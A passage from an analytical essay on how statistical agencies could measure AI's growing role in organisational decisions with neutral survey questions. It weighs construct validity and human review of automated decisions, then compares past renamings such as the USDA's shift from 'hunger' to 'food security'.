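Germany's rate is 16.5% in the survey of enterprise risks and 78% in the OECD's survey of employers. Denmark has the highest rate in the EU in one survey of workers and falls below the EU average in the other. De Micheli and colleagues think the OECD's figures are probably higher because its question is broader. The survey of enterprise risks asks whether firms use "machines, systems or computers" to monitor performance, while the OECD asks about software "to partially or fully automate" monitoring. But the surveys also cover different items and sizes of firm, and question different people, so nobody can tell how much of the 61-point gap in Germany comes from the wording.

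Experiments can isolate the effect of wording by giving similar groups different versions of a question. Donald Rugg reported an example in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1941. In one poll, 46% of Americans said the United States should "forbid" public speeches against democracy, while 62% of a comparable sample said it should not "allow" them. The two answers mean the same thing, yet support for a ban differed by 16 points. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found another large gap when they repeated the experiment in the 1970s. Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Norbert Schwarz later suggested that people without a strong opinion tend to answer no to both versions because they don't want to endorse either action.

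The choice between "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" makes an even bigger difference. In 1984 the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, randomly gave respondents one phrase or the other and asked whether the country was spending too much, too little or about the right amount on it. About 25% said too little was spent on "welfare", while about 64% said too little was spent on "assistance to the poor". Tom W. Smith, who directed the survey, thought that "welfare" made people think of waste and bureaucracy. The two phrases may also bring different programmes to mind, so some of the difference could come from opinions about the programmes themselves.

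Both experiments measured opinions, which people often form while answering. A manager reporting whether anyone approved last month's loan refusals is harder to sway, because there is a fact to report and probably a record of it. Tone alone should not be expected to shift answers to such a question by 39 points. The experiments are more relevant to a question about "losing control", because the respondent would have to form an opinion to answer it.

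### Four ways to ask

An agency that wanted to know who makes decisions in organizations could ask any of the four questions below. They are ordered from an accusation to a question about an event that somebody could check.

| Question | What it presupposes | Verdict | Implied cause | Can a respondent observe the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Has your organization lost control of decisions to AI?" | The organization used to have control | Strongly negative | AI | No, because "control" has no agreed test |
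| "Has AI reduced the role of people in your organization's decisions?" | People used to have a role that AI could reduce | Mildly negative for many readers | AI | Only by comparing past and present and judging the cause |
| "Does your organization use software to make or support decisions?" | Very little | None | None | Yes, but almost any office software qualifies |
| "For which of these decisions did software's output take effect without a person approving it?" | At least one decision qualifies, unless the form offers "none" | None | None | Yes, if the respondent knows the procedure |

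The question about lost control would be hard to defend as impartial. Managers are also likely to answer it defensively, because few would tell the government that they had lost control of their own company. A manager could honestly answer no even if software made every decision, reasoning that the board chose the software and can switch it off.

Asking whether AI has reduced people's role is better, but it allows for change in only one direction. An agency could fix that by asking whether people's role has grown, shrunk or stayed the same. The respondent would still need to remember how the firm used to operate and judge whether AI caused the change.

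A lender that opened two years ago may have always let software refuse applications without review. Its manager would truthfully say that the firm has not lost control to AI and that AI has not reduced anyone's role, because no person ever had that role. She would answer yes to the broad question about software, but so would the manager of a lender that only prints its loan files from a database. Only the question about approval would distinguish the two lenders. That question would also identify an older bank that has used fixed scoring rules since the 1990s, which neither question about AI would do. A survey with plain wording can therefore find cases that the alarming wording would miss, as well as make the subject easier to accept.

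The question about approval still needs work. "For which of these" suggests that at least one must apply, so the form should add "if any". The question needs a reference period and a list of decisions that suits the respondent's industry, since a bakery, for example, doesn't make lending decisions. It also misses cases where a loan officer signs off on everything the system decides, because a person did approve those outcomes.

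A fuller version would give the manager a short list of decisions and four boxes for each:

- no software produced an output about the case;
- a person decided after seeing the software's output;
- the software's proposed outcome took effect after a person approved it;
- the software's outcome took effect without a person approving it.

A firm might tick more than one box for the same type of decision, for example if software approves small loans automatically and passes large ones to an officer. The agency could ask for the most common arrangement or let firms tick every box that applies. The answers would show how many organizations use each arrangement, but not how many decisions they make. A bank with a million applicants would therefore count the same as a credit union with a thousand unless the agency weighted them by size.

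Even five kinds of decision would mean 20 boxes, a lot for a form as short as the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, so a longer annual survey would suit them better. The agency would first have to use cognitive testing to find out what managers mean by "approve". Some may count a weekly glance at a dashboard, while others may count only a decision on each case. The agency could then give the new question to a random half of a pilot sample and the question about lost control to the other half. It could visit some firms in both groups to see which answers matched what their staff and software actually did.

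## What the neutral concept leaves out

An agency could visit firms to check whether managers had answered its question about approval correctly. Construct validity would still be a problem, because some readers would treat the count of automated decision systems as a measure of human influence, and even an accurate count might be a poor one.

### What construct validity requires

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explained the term "construct validity" soon after a committee of psychologists had introduced it. Psychologists needed the term for qualities such as anxiety, which no single observation fully defines. For a simple example, a researcher studying hunger can record exactly how long ago an animal last ate. But if hunger means the body's need for food, that time is only a rough guide, because the need also depends on how much energy the animal has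 used since.

Like the number of hours, a count of firms that use automated decision systems may be very accurate. It becomes doubtful only when somebody uses it to measure human influence.

Cronbach and Meehl defend a reading of this kind by looking for a pattern in the evidence. In their made-up example, a test of proneness to anxiety agrees fairly well with other students' ratings of how tense a person is, and with an established anxiety scale. It has almost no connection with social class or career plans, so it probably doesn't measure academic ambition. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) want AI researchers to adopt such checks. In *Position*, they call agreement with related measures convergent validity. A measure has discriminant validity if it differs enough from measures of other things.

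An agency or its critics could run both checks on the share of decisions that software makes without human review. If that share reflects a loss of influence, it should be higher where rejected applicants rarely win an appeal, and it should not simply follow the size of firms or their spending on software. A failed check would still be hard to interpret. Suppose unreviewed decisions doubled while as many people as before felt they had a say in politics. Cronbach and Meehl warn that when two measures disagree, either measure or the concept itself could be at fault.

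Economic statisticians may have had little practice with these checks. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) notes that economists have mostly worked with things they can observe fairly directly, such as prices, schooling and employment, and have paid less attention to construct validity than psychologists and survey designers have.

### Which metrics the count would cover

Kulveit and colleagues proposed metrics for the economy, culture and politics. In a study for the research organization RAND, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) also want organizations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making after handing it over. The table compares these proposals with what an agency would learn from counting organizations that use automated decision systems.

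| Proposed metric | What the count would show | What else researchers would need |
|---|---|---|
| Major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | Part of it: firms where software decides individual cases | The number and importance of the decisions, and who sets strategy |
| Spending by AI systems without supervision | Part of it, if the form lists purchasing | The amounts |
| AI in legal processes, policy-making and security services | Part of it, if the survey covers public bodies | Who drafts the options that officials choose between |
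| Labour share and AI share of GDP | Nothing | National accounts, which already yield the labour share |
| Wealth in AI-reliant and people-centred industries | Nothing | Data on who owns what in each industry |
| Human share of popular content, relationships with AI, changes in how culture spreads | Nothing | Studies of content and surveys of individuals |
| AI models' ability to persuade people or invent ideologies | Nothing | Laboratory tests and monitoring of deployed systems |
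| Complexity of legislation | Nothing | Analysis of legal texts |
| Whether democratic mechanisms influence outcomes | Nothing | Studies of how policy responds to voters |
| Whether people could take decisions back | Nothing | Evidence that staff could still do the work |

The count would therefore cover some economic and administrative decisions, but not voting, culture or whether people can reverse a delegation. The last omission matters a great deal for the theory, because Kulveit and colleagues fear a loss of influence that people cannot undo.

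In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why a loss of control might be permanent: AI systems that held the power would have to give it back, people might no longer have the skills to take over, and removing the systems from everything that depended on them would be expensive and complicated. A survey could address the last two at a single firm, such as a lender, by asking whether staff had handled any loan applications without the software in the past year and how long they would take to clear a week's applications by hand. A lender with ten trained loan officers and one that dismissed its last officer years ago may both let software decide alone, but only the first could easily return those decisions to people.

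The count would also miss influence that comes before the decision. Moon and Boudreaux use the term "agenda control" for cases where AI systems shape which options reach the people who choose. Suppose a company receives 500 applications for a job, and its software forwards ten to a manager, who interviews all ten and picks one. If an agency asks only who decided whom to hire, the company will truthfully report that a person did, even though software rejected 490 people without anyone's approval. The agency can catch this case by also asking who decided whom to interview, but many options never appear on any list. A minister who chooses between three policies drafted by an AI system may never learn that a fourth was possible.

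### Two economies with the same headline figure

Even for the decisions it covers, a count of organizations leaves out how much the systems decide and how well people check them. The following example uses invented numbers to show how much two economies with the same count could differ. In both A and B, 40% of firms use automated decision systems. Let *d* be the share of decisions in those firms that the systems make, and *r* the share of the systems' decisions that people effectively review, meaning that a reviewer examines the case and would change a bad outcome. The share of all decisions in those firms that the systems make without effective review is then *d* × (1 − *r*).

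| Invented figures | Economy A | Economy B |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use automated decision systems | 40% | 40% |
| Decisions in those firms that systems make (*d*) | 10% | 70% |
| Share of those that people effectively review (*r*) | 50% | 10% |
| Decisions in those firms that take effect unreviewed | 5% | 63% |
| The same as a share of all firms' decisions, if every firm makes equally many | 2% | 25.2% |

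A newspaper comparing A and B by the headline figure would report no difference, but an applicant at a firm that uses such systems is more than twelve times as likely to get an unreviewed decision in B as in A.

The headline figure can also rise when human influence increases. Suppose that a year later half of B's firms use automated decision systems, but a new law has raised effective review from 10% to 80%. The headline figure has risen by ten points, but the unreviewed share has fallen from 63% to 14% in the firms that use the systems, and from about 25% to 7% across the economy. Anyone who took the headline figure as a measure of human influence would think that people had lost influence that year, when they had gained it, at least over these decisions.

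The fuller, four-box question would help somewhat. The agency could also ask roughly what share of last month's decisions fell into each box, which a large lender could probably answer from its records. That would give a fair estimate of *d*, but *r* is much harder to get from a questionnaire.

### When a reviewer only endorses the output

Many firms in B may have a person who approves each outcome, and they would report this on the form. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, argue that human review can turn into a rubber stamp, especially when cases are numerous or urgent. The software then supplies the options and a recommendation, which the reviewer quickly endorses. They think a reviewer needs time, information, incentives and mental engagement to contest the result.

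Their paper makes an argument and reports no measurements of its own. The older research they cite is mixed. People sometimes rely too much on automated systems and sometimes too little, and some stop trusting a system after seeing it make a mistake. In other experiments, people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno conclude that nobody yet has enough evidence to say how widely people substitute AI output for their own judgement. A statistician therefore can't assume either that approval works or that it is worthless.

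Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and whether a system handles one task or many. Firms may already record overrides and the time spent on each file, so an agency could ask for this data. Neither measure is easy to interpret. A reviewer who overrides 1% of recommendations may be careless, or the software may be wrong only 1% of the time. Three minutes may be enough to review a small loan but not a mortgage.

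A forum post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, proposes testing reviewers more directly by sending them cases they ought to flag and seeing whether they do. If a bank slipped 20 faulty files into a loan officer's queue and she caught 18, her approval would mean much more than if she caught two. A reader replied that such tests mostly catch the failures people expect. A reviewer may notice an error but stay silent for fear of liability, or the organization may take weeks to act on her warning.

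A statistical agency could hardly plant false loan applications in private companies, particularly through a voluntary survey. A bank regulator, or researchers with the bank's permission, might be able to. *CIRCLE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in real settings, describes a less intrusive version in which researchers observe how often a teacher checks AI-generated quizzes against what pupils are supposed to learn. Studies like these could estimate *r* for a few hundred workplaces and show how far it differs from what managers report. If those workplaces were reasonably typical, researchers could then apply a rough correction to the agency's figures.

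Publishing the indicator could make the problem worse. Wallach and colleagues count the consequences of measurement as part of its validity. If newspapers ranked industries by the share of decisions made without human approval, some firms might hire a person to approve everything, and the indicator would improve even though nobody had gained any influence.

### Unreviewed decisions under rules that people control

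Even if researchers knew exactly how many decisions took effect without effective review, they would still not know how much influence people had.

In a hypothetical housing benefit scheme, software estimates a fair rent for each household's area, calculates the payment and sends it without an official reviewing the case. But parliament wrote the formula after an election fought partly over rents, the ministry publishes it, and voters who think the benefit too generous can elect a government that will cut it. People have arguably lost no influence over the benefit, and may have gained some if local officials used to ignore the law and pay people they liked.

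This fits the definition in another forum essay, *human empowerment in an ai society*, which defines disempowerment as humans "or human-endorsed values" losing causal influence over decisions. The formula is a value that voters endorsed, and it determines every payment.

Now suppose officials examine each household's file carefully and often correct the software's arithmetic, but an AI system wrote the formula and ministers approved it without understanding it. The unreviewed share is zero, but people have less influence over housing policy than in the first case, so the indicator would rank the two countries in the wrong order.

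Voters and ministers influence the rules, but an indicator based on review covers only reviewers' influence on individual cases, and the importance of those cases depends on how much discretion the rule leaves. Control over the rules may also be weaker than it looks. If the rule is a formula with 4,000 parameters and nobody in parliament can explain what changing one of them would do, voters have a formal power they can't use very well. The forum post on measuring disempowerment compares this to being given a remote control for the universe without an explanation of the buttons, which wouldn't make someone especially powerful.

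The post also objects that many proposed metrics don't distinguish empowering from disempowering AI use, a problem that Kulveit and colleagues leave open. If everyone let AI write all their computer code, they might have just as much control over what the code was for, and many would be delighted. A survey would record Boudreaux simply as an AI user, but he describes both a gain and a risk. Though he worries about the erosion of human agency, he says his own has grown in many ways because AI lets him build apps and simulations he could never have made before. He also tries to write down his own ideas before asking the model anything, because he expects to accept whatever it offers.

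This objection holds against any count of AI use presented as a measure of lost influence, including use in automated decision systems. A bank supervisor can still use a figure on unreviewed loan refusals to decide where to look, and researchers can use it to choose industries in which to interview staff and applicants, as the post recommends for interpreting such metrics. But the figure is evidence about influence only when combined with other evidence, such as who can change the rules and whether applicants can appeal.

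### Dividing the work

The obvious remedy is for the agency to publish a descriptive series on automated decisions and for outside researchers to combine it with other data into an index of human influence. The researchers would defend the index under their own names.

The literature on measurement offers good support for this. The political scientists Adcock and Collier, in *Measurement Validity* (2002), stress the need to separate measurement issues from disputes about concepts. Wallach and colleagues build on their work and add that the separation lets more people take part in debates about concepts. For example, a cleaner whose loan application was refused can have a view on what influence means without knowing anything about sampling. The United Nations guidelines similarly separate an agency's policy-neutral release of data from policy officials' interpretation of it.

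Moon and Boudreaux's work shows why an outside body is better placed to build the index. Their model comes from social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. It starts from decisive coalitions, groups that can settle a decision if their members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would lose this power when any member left. In a hypothetical loan committee of three that decides by majority, any two members form a minimal coalition, so there are three such pairs. If software takes one seat, only one pair is entirely human. If software takes two seats, no pair is entirely human, and the two programs can outvote the remaining person whenever they agree. A count of automated decision systems would treat both mixed committees alike.

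Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. They say there are no widely accepted metrics for the erosion of human agency, so theirs will have to compete with others. They also recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in high-stakes decisions. Researchers at RAND can publish a metric and a recommendation together, but under its codes, a statistical agency could not make the recommendation. Even if it published only the metric, it might seem to be arguing for the recommendation.

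Outside researchers can also disagree openly. Suppose 23 of the 63 points in economy B came from software that reorders stock for shops. One research group might leave those points out because nobody's life depends on the reordering, and report 40%. Another might keep them because purchasing is how firms exert economic power. Readers could see why the two figures differ, and the agency would not have to choose between them.

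This arrangement has weaknesses, because researchers can only combine data that somebody has collected. If the agency published only the 40% headline, no choice of weights would separate A from B, so the agency has to collect enough detail to make the index possible. This gives it some responsibility for the concept, because people who use the data can't see any decision it leaves off the list. Researchers would also have to find their own data on culture, voting and reversibility. An index funded by a three-year grant may end just as a trend starts to appear, whereas an official series can continue for decades.

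Access is another difficulty, because researchers need the records of individual firms, with the names removed, to analyse combinations of answers. The United Nations guidelines allow agencies to limit such records to accredited researchers if they treat everyone in the same category alike under published rules. Agencies would therefore have to give researchers who dismiss gradual disempowerment the records on the same terms as those who fear it. This would improve the index, since its critics could recalculate it.

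On balance, the division seems worth having, mainly because the alternatives are worse. An agency that built the index itself would have to decide whose influence counts and by how much. If nobody built one, readers would use the headline figure instead.

### Explaining the gap

An agency can make that mistake less likely. The United Nations guidelines advise agencies to inform users about "gaps between the measured statistical concept and the user's concept of interest", for instance in the quality reports that accompany statistics. For this series, the explanation could be short:

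- The figures show how many organizations used software to make or support certain decisions, and whether a person approved the outcome.
- They do not show how carefully that person reviewed it, or how important the decisions were.
- They do not cover elections, culture, or whether people could change the rules or stop using the software.
- A rise does not by itself mean that people have lost influence, and a fall does not mean that they have gained it.

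The agency should put this explanation beside the headline figure, since few journalists read quality reports. It could also correct newspapers that ignore it, as the United Nations principles entitle agencies to comment on misuse of their statistics. But the guidelines warn that entering a public debate may make an agency look defensive or partial. Pointing to a note it had published before anyone knew the results would be safer than writing a new one during a dispute.

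The note would also mention human influence, so a plain name would not keep the subject out of the agency's publications altogether. The agency could discuss influence as something some users care about, without claiming to have measured it.

### Reframing and disguise

Reframing replaces a value-laden name or definition with a descriptive one, and anyone can know the reason for the change. People who want an agency to count automated decision systems because they fear disempowerment might be tempted to leave that reason out. That would be disguise rather than reframing, because they would be using the descriptive name to hide their reason from people who would want to know it.

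The website *Tracking AI Influence* is an example of open reframing. Its title is neutral, but the text directly below explains the concern about gradual disempowerment and links to longer accounts of it. A visitor who thinks the concern is exaggerated can take that framing into account.

Suppose instead that a group told an agency it wanted the figures to study productivity, while planning to publish them as an index of disempowerment. This would mislead the agency about who needed the statistics and why, which it has to know to set its priorities. It would also mislead respondents. The United Nations guidelines call for informed consent when a survey is voluntary, and a manager who agrees to take part in a study of productivity has not agreed to contribute to an index of disempowerment.

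Giving a false account of what the data are for is different from keeping a belief private. Everyone who requests statistics has private motives, and a sponsor has no duty to disclose every fear about the future. Once the figures are public, anyone may use them for any purpose. A good question also stays good whoever thought of it, but that doesn't excuse the false account, because the agency might have chosen the same question for honest reasons if someone had offered any.

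Secrecy would also be unwise. The researchers who worry about disempowerment have published their views under their own names, so a journalist could easily connect them to the series. If an email then showed them discussing how to get the idea past the agency, critics would call the plain name a trick. Even if the definition and the sample were faultless, bank supervisors and consumer groups who relied on the series would have to defend it too. The United Nations guidelines warn that even minor offences or unfounded accusations can do long-lasting damage to a statistical institution's reputation, and that this damage is extremely difficult to reverse. An accusation supported by an email would do more damage than an unfounded one.

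Openness has a price, since some officials may refuse a request that mentions catastrophe. Sponsors can reduce this risk by finding other users first and by keeping their theory separate from the question they propose. An honest request would state:

- who the sponsors are and who funds them;
- that some of them expect AI to reduce human influence, perhaps permanently, and want evidence of whether this is happening;
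- which other users want the figures, and for which decisions;
- that the sponsors plan to combine the figures with other data into an index, which they will publish as their own work;
- what the figures cannot show, and which results would count against the sponsors' theory;
- that the agency alone will decide the wording, the sample and the release.

Respondents need less detail. The agency could explain on the form that the figures will help governments, businesses and researchers understand how organizations use software in decisions, and that some researchers will use them to study whether people are losing influence to AI. Mentioning the research on AI might make managers defensive. The agency could test this by including that statement for a random half of the pilot sample. If the answers differed noticeably, it could move the statement to a page about the survey's uses, linked from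 the form, where managers who wondered about the purpose could read it before answering.

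## Whether renaming has helped contested subjects before

Sponsors who are open about their reasons still need to know whether a descriptive name would help. The argument for reframing has three premises:

1. A neutral name removes the appearance of advocacy.
2. That appearance was what kept the subject out of official statistics.
3. The renamed concept still serves the people who wanted the figures.

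If all three are true, renaming a subject makes agencies more likely to take it up. If an agency rejected the subject because nobody could define it or pay for the survey, a new name would change little. People who rename a subject also tend to redefine it, so a success credited to the new name may be due to the new definition.

Hunger in the United States is the best-documented case. Researchers redefined the whole subject around 1990, and in 2006 the government changed only the labels. Foreign control of companies in Canada, killings of women, and the depletion of America's natural resources provide shorter comparisons.

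### From "hunger" to "food insecurity"

Hunger became a national issue in the United States after Senators Joseph Clark and Robert Kennedy visited the Mississippi Delta in April 1967. A year later CBS broadcast the documentary "Hunger in America". Over the next two decades officials, academics and campaigners tried to count the hungry without agreeing on what "hunger" meant. Some used medical data on malnutrition, and others used poverty rates or the number of people asking for food aid. The National Research Council's *Food Insecurity and Hunger in the United States* (2006), a review by an expert panel, attributes some of the disagreement to competing professional and political agendas.

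In the early 1980s many people believed that hunger was spreading again, and President Reagan appointed a task force to investigate. Its 1984 report distinguished two meanings of the word. In the clinical sense, hunger is the physical effect of going without proper nutrition for a long time, and the task force found no evidence that this was a major problem, except possibly among homeless people. In the everyday sense, hunger means being unable, even occasionally, to get enough food, and the task force had no doubt that this existed in America. But nobody could say how many people it affected, which the task force regretted because policy discussions became "unhelpfully heated" without solid figures.

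In 1990 a panel of nutrition experts proposed a different concept, food security, which meant that all people had access at all times to enough food for an active, healthy life. Food insecurity meant that this access was limited or uncertain. Hunger, meaning a painful sensation, became one possible consequence of food insecurity. The panel suggested that the new terms might let researchers and policymakers confront the issue "on a more objective basis", which is very close to the argument for reframing.

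Congress passed a nutrition monitoring law the same year. It had 47 cosponsors from both parties, and President George H. W. Bush signed it, according to *The Last U.S. Hunger Data*, by the think tank CSIS. The plan that followed called for a standard way to measure "food insecurity" or "food insufficiency". At a conference in January 1994, experts agreed that food insecurity was the most important thing to measure, though the National Research Council records that some participants wanted to keep hunger in the project "as a device for advocacy".

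The Census Bureau tested the questions and added them to the Current Population Survey in April 1995 for the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). Households without children answer up to 10 questions, and those with children up to 18. The mildest is whether people worried that their food would run out, and the most severe is whether a child ever went a whole day without eating. The questions specify a lack of money as the reason, so people who are dieting or too busy for lunch don't count. One question, for example, is whether the respondent was ever hungry but didn't eat because there wasn't enough money for food.

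The USDA classified households as "food secure", "food insecure without hunger" or "food insecure with hunger" by the number of problems they reported. "Hunger", the most charged word in the debate, therefore stayed in the name of the worst category, and the figures still entered official statistics. This is evidence against the view that the word had been keeping them out. The National Research Council describes the lack of a standard working definition as a major obstacle to earlier estimates, and the researchers removed that obstacle between 1990 and 1995. The new name may have helped people with different politics agree on a definition, but the history doesn't show how much it contributed.

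### Why the USDA dropped "hunger"

In 2003 the USDA asked the National Academies to review its methods and language. The National Research Council appointed ten experts, who objected to the label "food insecure with hunger" mainly because the survey did not measure hunger.

One adult answers the USDA's food security survey for the whole household. She may skip dinner so that her children can eat, or everyone may live on cheap, monotonous food without going hungry. The USDA classified households by the number of problems they reported, so a household could be labeled "with hunger" even though the respondent had never said she was hungry. In later figures for the most severe category, published in *Definitions of Food Security*, by the USDA's Economic Research Service, 97% of households reported that an adult had cut or skipped meals for lack of money, but only 65% of respondents said they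 had been hungry and not eaten. Under the old label, about a third of these households would have counted as "with hunger" although the respondent had not reported any.

The panel took the label seriously because most people never look at the data behind it. Journalists, for example, report how many people are below the poverty line but rarely the incomes on either side of it. Politics was part of the discussion, since the National Research Council called hunger a "politically sensitive and evocative label". But the panel also recommended that the USDA develop a separate measure of hunger, based on individuals, which suggests that it wasn't trying to avoid the subject.

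The panel accepted the household as the unit for measuring food insecurity and objected only to a label that describes an individual's physical sensation. This reasonably answers a possible objection that its standard is stricter than the one statisticians apply elsewhere, since statisticians routinely treat a household's income as if its members shared it equally.

In November 2006 the USDA renamed "food insecurity without hunger" to "low food security" and "food insecurity with hunger" to "very low food security". It kept the same methods, so the figures from before and after the change are directly comparable. The public reaction is therefore unusually good evidence of the effect a new name can have by itself.

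Mark Nord, the annual report's lead author, defended the change by saying that "hungry" was "not a scientifically accurate term for the specific phenomenon being measured", as Williamson reported in *U.S. drops ‘hungry’ from report*. David Beckmann, president of the anti-hunger group Bread for the World, called the new wording a "politically motivated resort to jargon" in The Alabama Baptist's *‘Hunger’ now dubbed ‘very low food security’*. The Washington Post called it "linguistic airbrushing", according to Time's *What It Means to Go Hungry*. The USDA had waited until after election day to publish, and the Los Angeles Times' *Hungry?* reported accusations that the Bush administration was playing politics with hunger.

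The USDA had a good statistical reason for the new labels, but many people still saw them as an attempt to hide a problem. An agency that replaced "disempowerment" with a plainer word in an existing series could expect similar complaints. It would probably face fewer if it used the plainer word from the beginning, because campaigners would have no familiar term to defend.

The accusation of hiding the problem was partly unfair. A blog post from the day of the release, *USDA reports today that respondents experienced hunger in 2.9% of American households* (2006), pointed out that the report still contained the answers to the question about being hungry. The critics had a better complaint about the new measure of individual hunger, which the panel had recommended along with the new labels. The USDA quickly adopted the labels, which removed the word "hunger" from the headline figures, but did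 not produce the measure that was supposed to give the word a proper meaning. Nord told the Washington Post that research could not reveal much about hunger without wide agreement on what the word should mean, and Williamson thought the department's economists were unlikely to try.

### How the series ended

The neutral labels were almost 19 years old when the USDA (2025) announced on 20 September that it would stop publishing the reports. It called them "redundant, costly, politicized, and extraneous" and "subjective, liberal fodder". The department said the Clinton administration had created the study to support more generous food stamps (the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, or SNAP). It added that food insecurity had barely changed although SNAP spending rose by more than 87% between 2019 and 2023.

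CSIS disputes most of this. The survey began under President Clinton, but it grew out of the bipartisan law signed by his Republican predecessor. Its results did not always favor Democrats. They showed food insecurity steady at 10.5% of households in 2019 and 2020, despite the pandemic, which reflected well on the first Trump administration. CSIS also found no real substitute for the survey. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse Survey had only one question on whether people had enough to eat and a response rate between 1% and 10%, compared with 74% for the USDA's survey in 2023.

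The claim that food insecurity had barely changed is also hard to accept. The rate for 2024 was 13.7%, about 30% higher than in 2019, though not statistically different from the 2023 rate. Even a flat rate would not have shown that the figures were useless. The National Research Council had warned in 2006 that food insecurity depends on many things besides food programmes, so higher spending may have offset higher prices. If the spending had achieved nothing, a critic of food stamps would have had good reason to keep publishing the evidence.

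The department was right that people used the figures in political arguments. CSIS notes that legislators reportedly drew on the report when they requested more money for food programmes. But the professional codes don't treat a statistic as partial just because one side finds it useful. In its press release, the department did not object to the name or identify any fault in the questions or the sample.

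Critics suspect that the administration wanted to avoid bad news. In July 2025, two months before the announcement, President Trump signed a law that cut food stamps. Douglas (2026) reports in *Analysis-Trump cut to food security survey could make measuring US hunger harder* that about 4.7 million people, or 11% of participants, had lost their benefits by July 2026. The timing doesn't prove a motive, but it is easier to explain if the administration feared the results than if it disliked the wording.

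The law offered the series little protection. Congress had asked in 1990 for a plan to monitor nutrition, but the USDA evidently did not think this required the annual report, since its announcement promised to keep giving priority to "statutory requirements". According to McConnell's *Food Insecurity Remained High in 2024, Administration Ends Data Collection*, the department published its last report on 30 December 2025 and cancelled that month's survey. McConnell, who writes for a think tank opposed to the food stamp cuts, wants Congress to make annual collection compulsory. To Vima's *Trump Cuts Food Survey, Raising Hunger Data Concerns* reports that Maine's legislators passed a law in March 2026 creating a state survey, and that Democrats in Congress have introduced bills to restore the federal one.

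Campaigners have filled part of the gap. Virginia's food banks commissioned a University of Chicago study, which found that 43% of households in Southeastern Virginia and the Eastern Shore were food insecure. Earlier federal figures for Hampton Roads, the main urban area there, were between 15% and 20%, according to WVTF's *Half of Hampton Roads’ households may not know where their next meal* (2026). The new survey asked everyone the USDA's questions, whereas the federal survey skipped most of them for households that had incomes above 185% of the poverty line and reported no trouble on two preliminary questions.

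This difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because USDA research cited by the National Research Council found that the shortcut missed very few food-insecure households. Conditions may have worsened, or the two surveys may have reached different kinds of people. A federal figure for the same year would have helped explain the gap. The government ended a series it considered politicized, so the public now relies more on figures that food banks and anti-hunger groups pay for. Another such group, Hunger Free America, has surveyed Maryland using many of the old federal questions, according to Fox 5 DC's *New report examining Maryland hunger set for release Wednesday*.

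Bread for the World, whose president attacked the new labels in 2006, has since published *The Case for Restoring Household Food Security Data* (2026). The group evidently thinks that figures under an unwelcome name are much better than no figures.

### Foreign control of Canadian companies

In the 1950s many Canadians worried that American companies were coming to dominate their economy, and a royal commission led by Walter Gordon, later finance minister, drew attention to the problem. In April 1962 Parliament passed the Corporations and Labour Unions Returns Act, which obliged companies to report who owned them. In an early report under the law, the Government of Canada (1965) stated openly that Parliament considered the information necessary to determine the "extent and effects" of ownership and control by non-residents. The law put the head of the national statistical agency in charge.

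"Domination" is a matter of opinion, but statisticians can measure control by counting votes. They treat a company as foreign-controlled if owners abroad hold most of its voting rights, directly or through a chain of other companies. A clerk can apply this rule without deciding whether the foreign owners are good for Canada. Statistics Canada has also made influence a technical category. *About the ICO review*, a guide to the agency's data on which companies own which, lists one code for corporations that are foreign owned and another for those "under foreign influence".

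The rule has the same weakness as a question about who approves a loan, because it records a formal power and not how anyone uses it. An American parent company may let the managers of its Canadian subsidiary do as they like. A factory with only Canadian shareholders may sell everything it makes to one American carmaker and have to accept the carmaker's terms. The statistics would count the subsidiary as foreign-controlled and the factory as Canadian. The law called for information on both the extent and the effects of foreign control, but a count of voting rights covers only the extent.

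The figures have nevertheless lasted for more than 60 years. The law was still in force in June 2026 under a shorter name. Its full title, in the Government of Canada's *Corporations Returns Act* (1985), now mentions only "financial and other statistics relating to the affairs of corporations". Statistics Canada must still report to Parliament every year on how widespread foreign control is.

Canada's experience supports a descriptive definition more than a neutral name. "Foreign control" still sounds worrying, and the legislators said plainly that they were worried. Statisticians did not have to persuade anyone that the subject was respectable, because Parliament had ordered them to collect the figures, but sponsors of statistics on human influence have no such law to rely on.

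### Killings of women

The word "femicide" contains an accusation. The feminist writer Diana Russell used it in 1976, at a Brussels tribunal on crimes against women, to argue that men kill many women because they are women. Campaigners in Latin America later used a related word, *feminicidio*, to also accuse governments of letting the killers go free. Many countries in the region have since made such killings a separate crime. Their legal definitions differ, so counts of the cases that each country's courts call femicide would not be comparable.

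The UN's crime office and UN Women drew up a common statistical framework, which the UN Statistical Commission endorsed in March 2022. Its title refers to the "gender-related killing of women and girls" and gives "femicide/feminicide" as an alternative term. Statisticians using the framework count intentional killings by a partner or another family member. They also count killings by other people if there are particular signs, for example if the killer had previously harassed the victim, held her captive or sexually assaulted her. Statisticians can look for these signs in police files without guessing what the killer was thinking.

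The framework keeps the campaigners' word beside the technical one, whereas the USDA removed "hunger" from its labels. A campaigner who searches for figures on femicide will find them, and a government that dislikes the word can use the technical one for the same count. This seems a good compromise, though it works only because both names can refer to the same cases. An agency could not add "also known as disempowerment" to a count of automated decisions, because many automated decisions take no influence away from anyone.

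"Gender-related" is not neutral either, since it links the killing to the victim's sex, but the list of observable signs makes the term usable. The framework has not solved the problem of missing data. According to the UN's crime office, the authorities recorded too little information about roughly four in ten women and girls killed in 2021 to show whether the killing was gender-related. The UN's global estimate of about 50,000 victims in 2024 covers only killings by partners and family members, because most countries cannot supply reliable figures for the rest. Better police records would do much more to fill these gaps than another change of name.

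### Environmental accounts in the United States

In April 1994 the Bureau of Economic Analysis published its first "Integrated Economic and Environmental Satellite Accounts". A satellite account is a set of figures linked to GDP but kept separate from it. The new accounts addressed a gap in the national accounts, which record income from selling oil or coal but subtract nothing for the oil or coal used up. The Bureau started with minerals and planned to add resources such as forests and fish, and later clean air and water.

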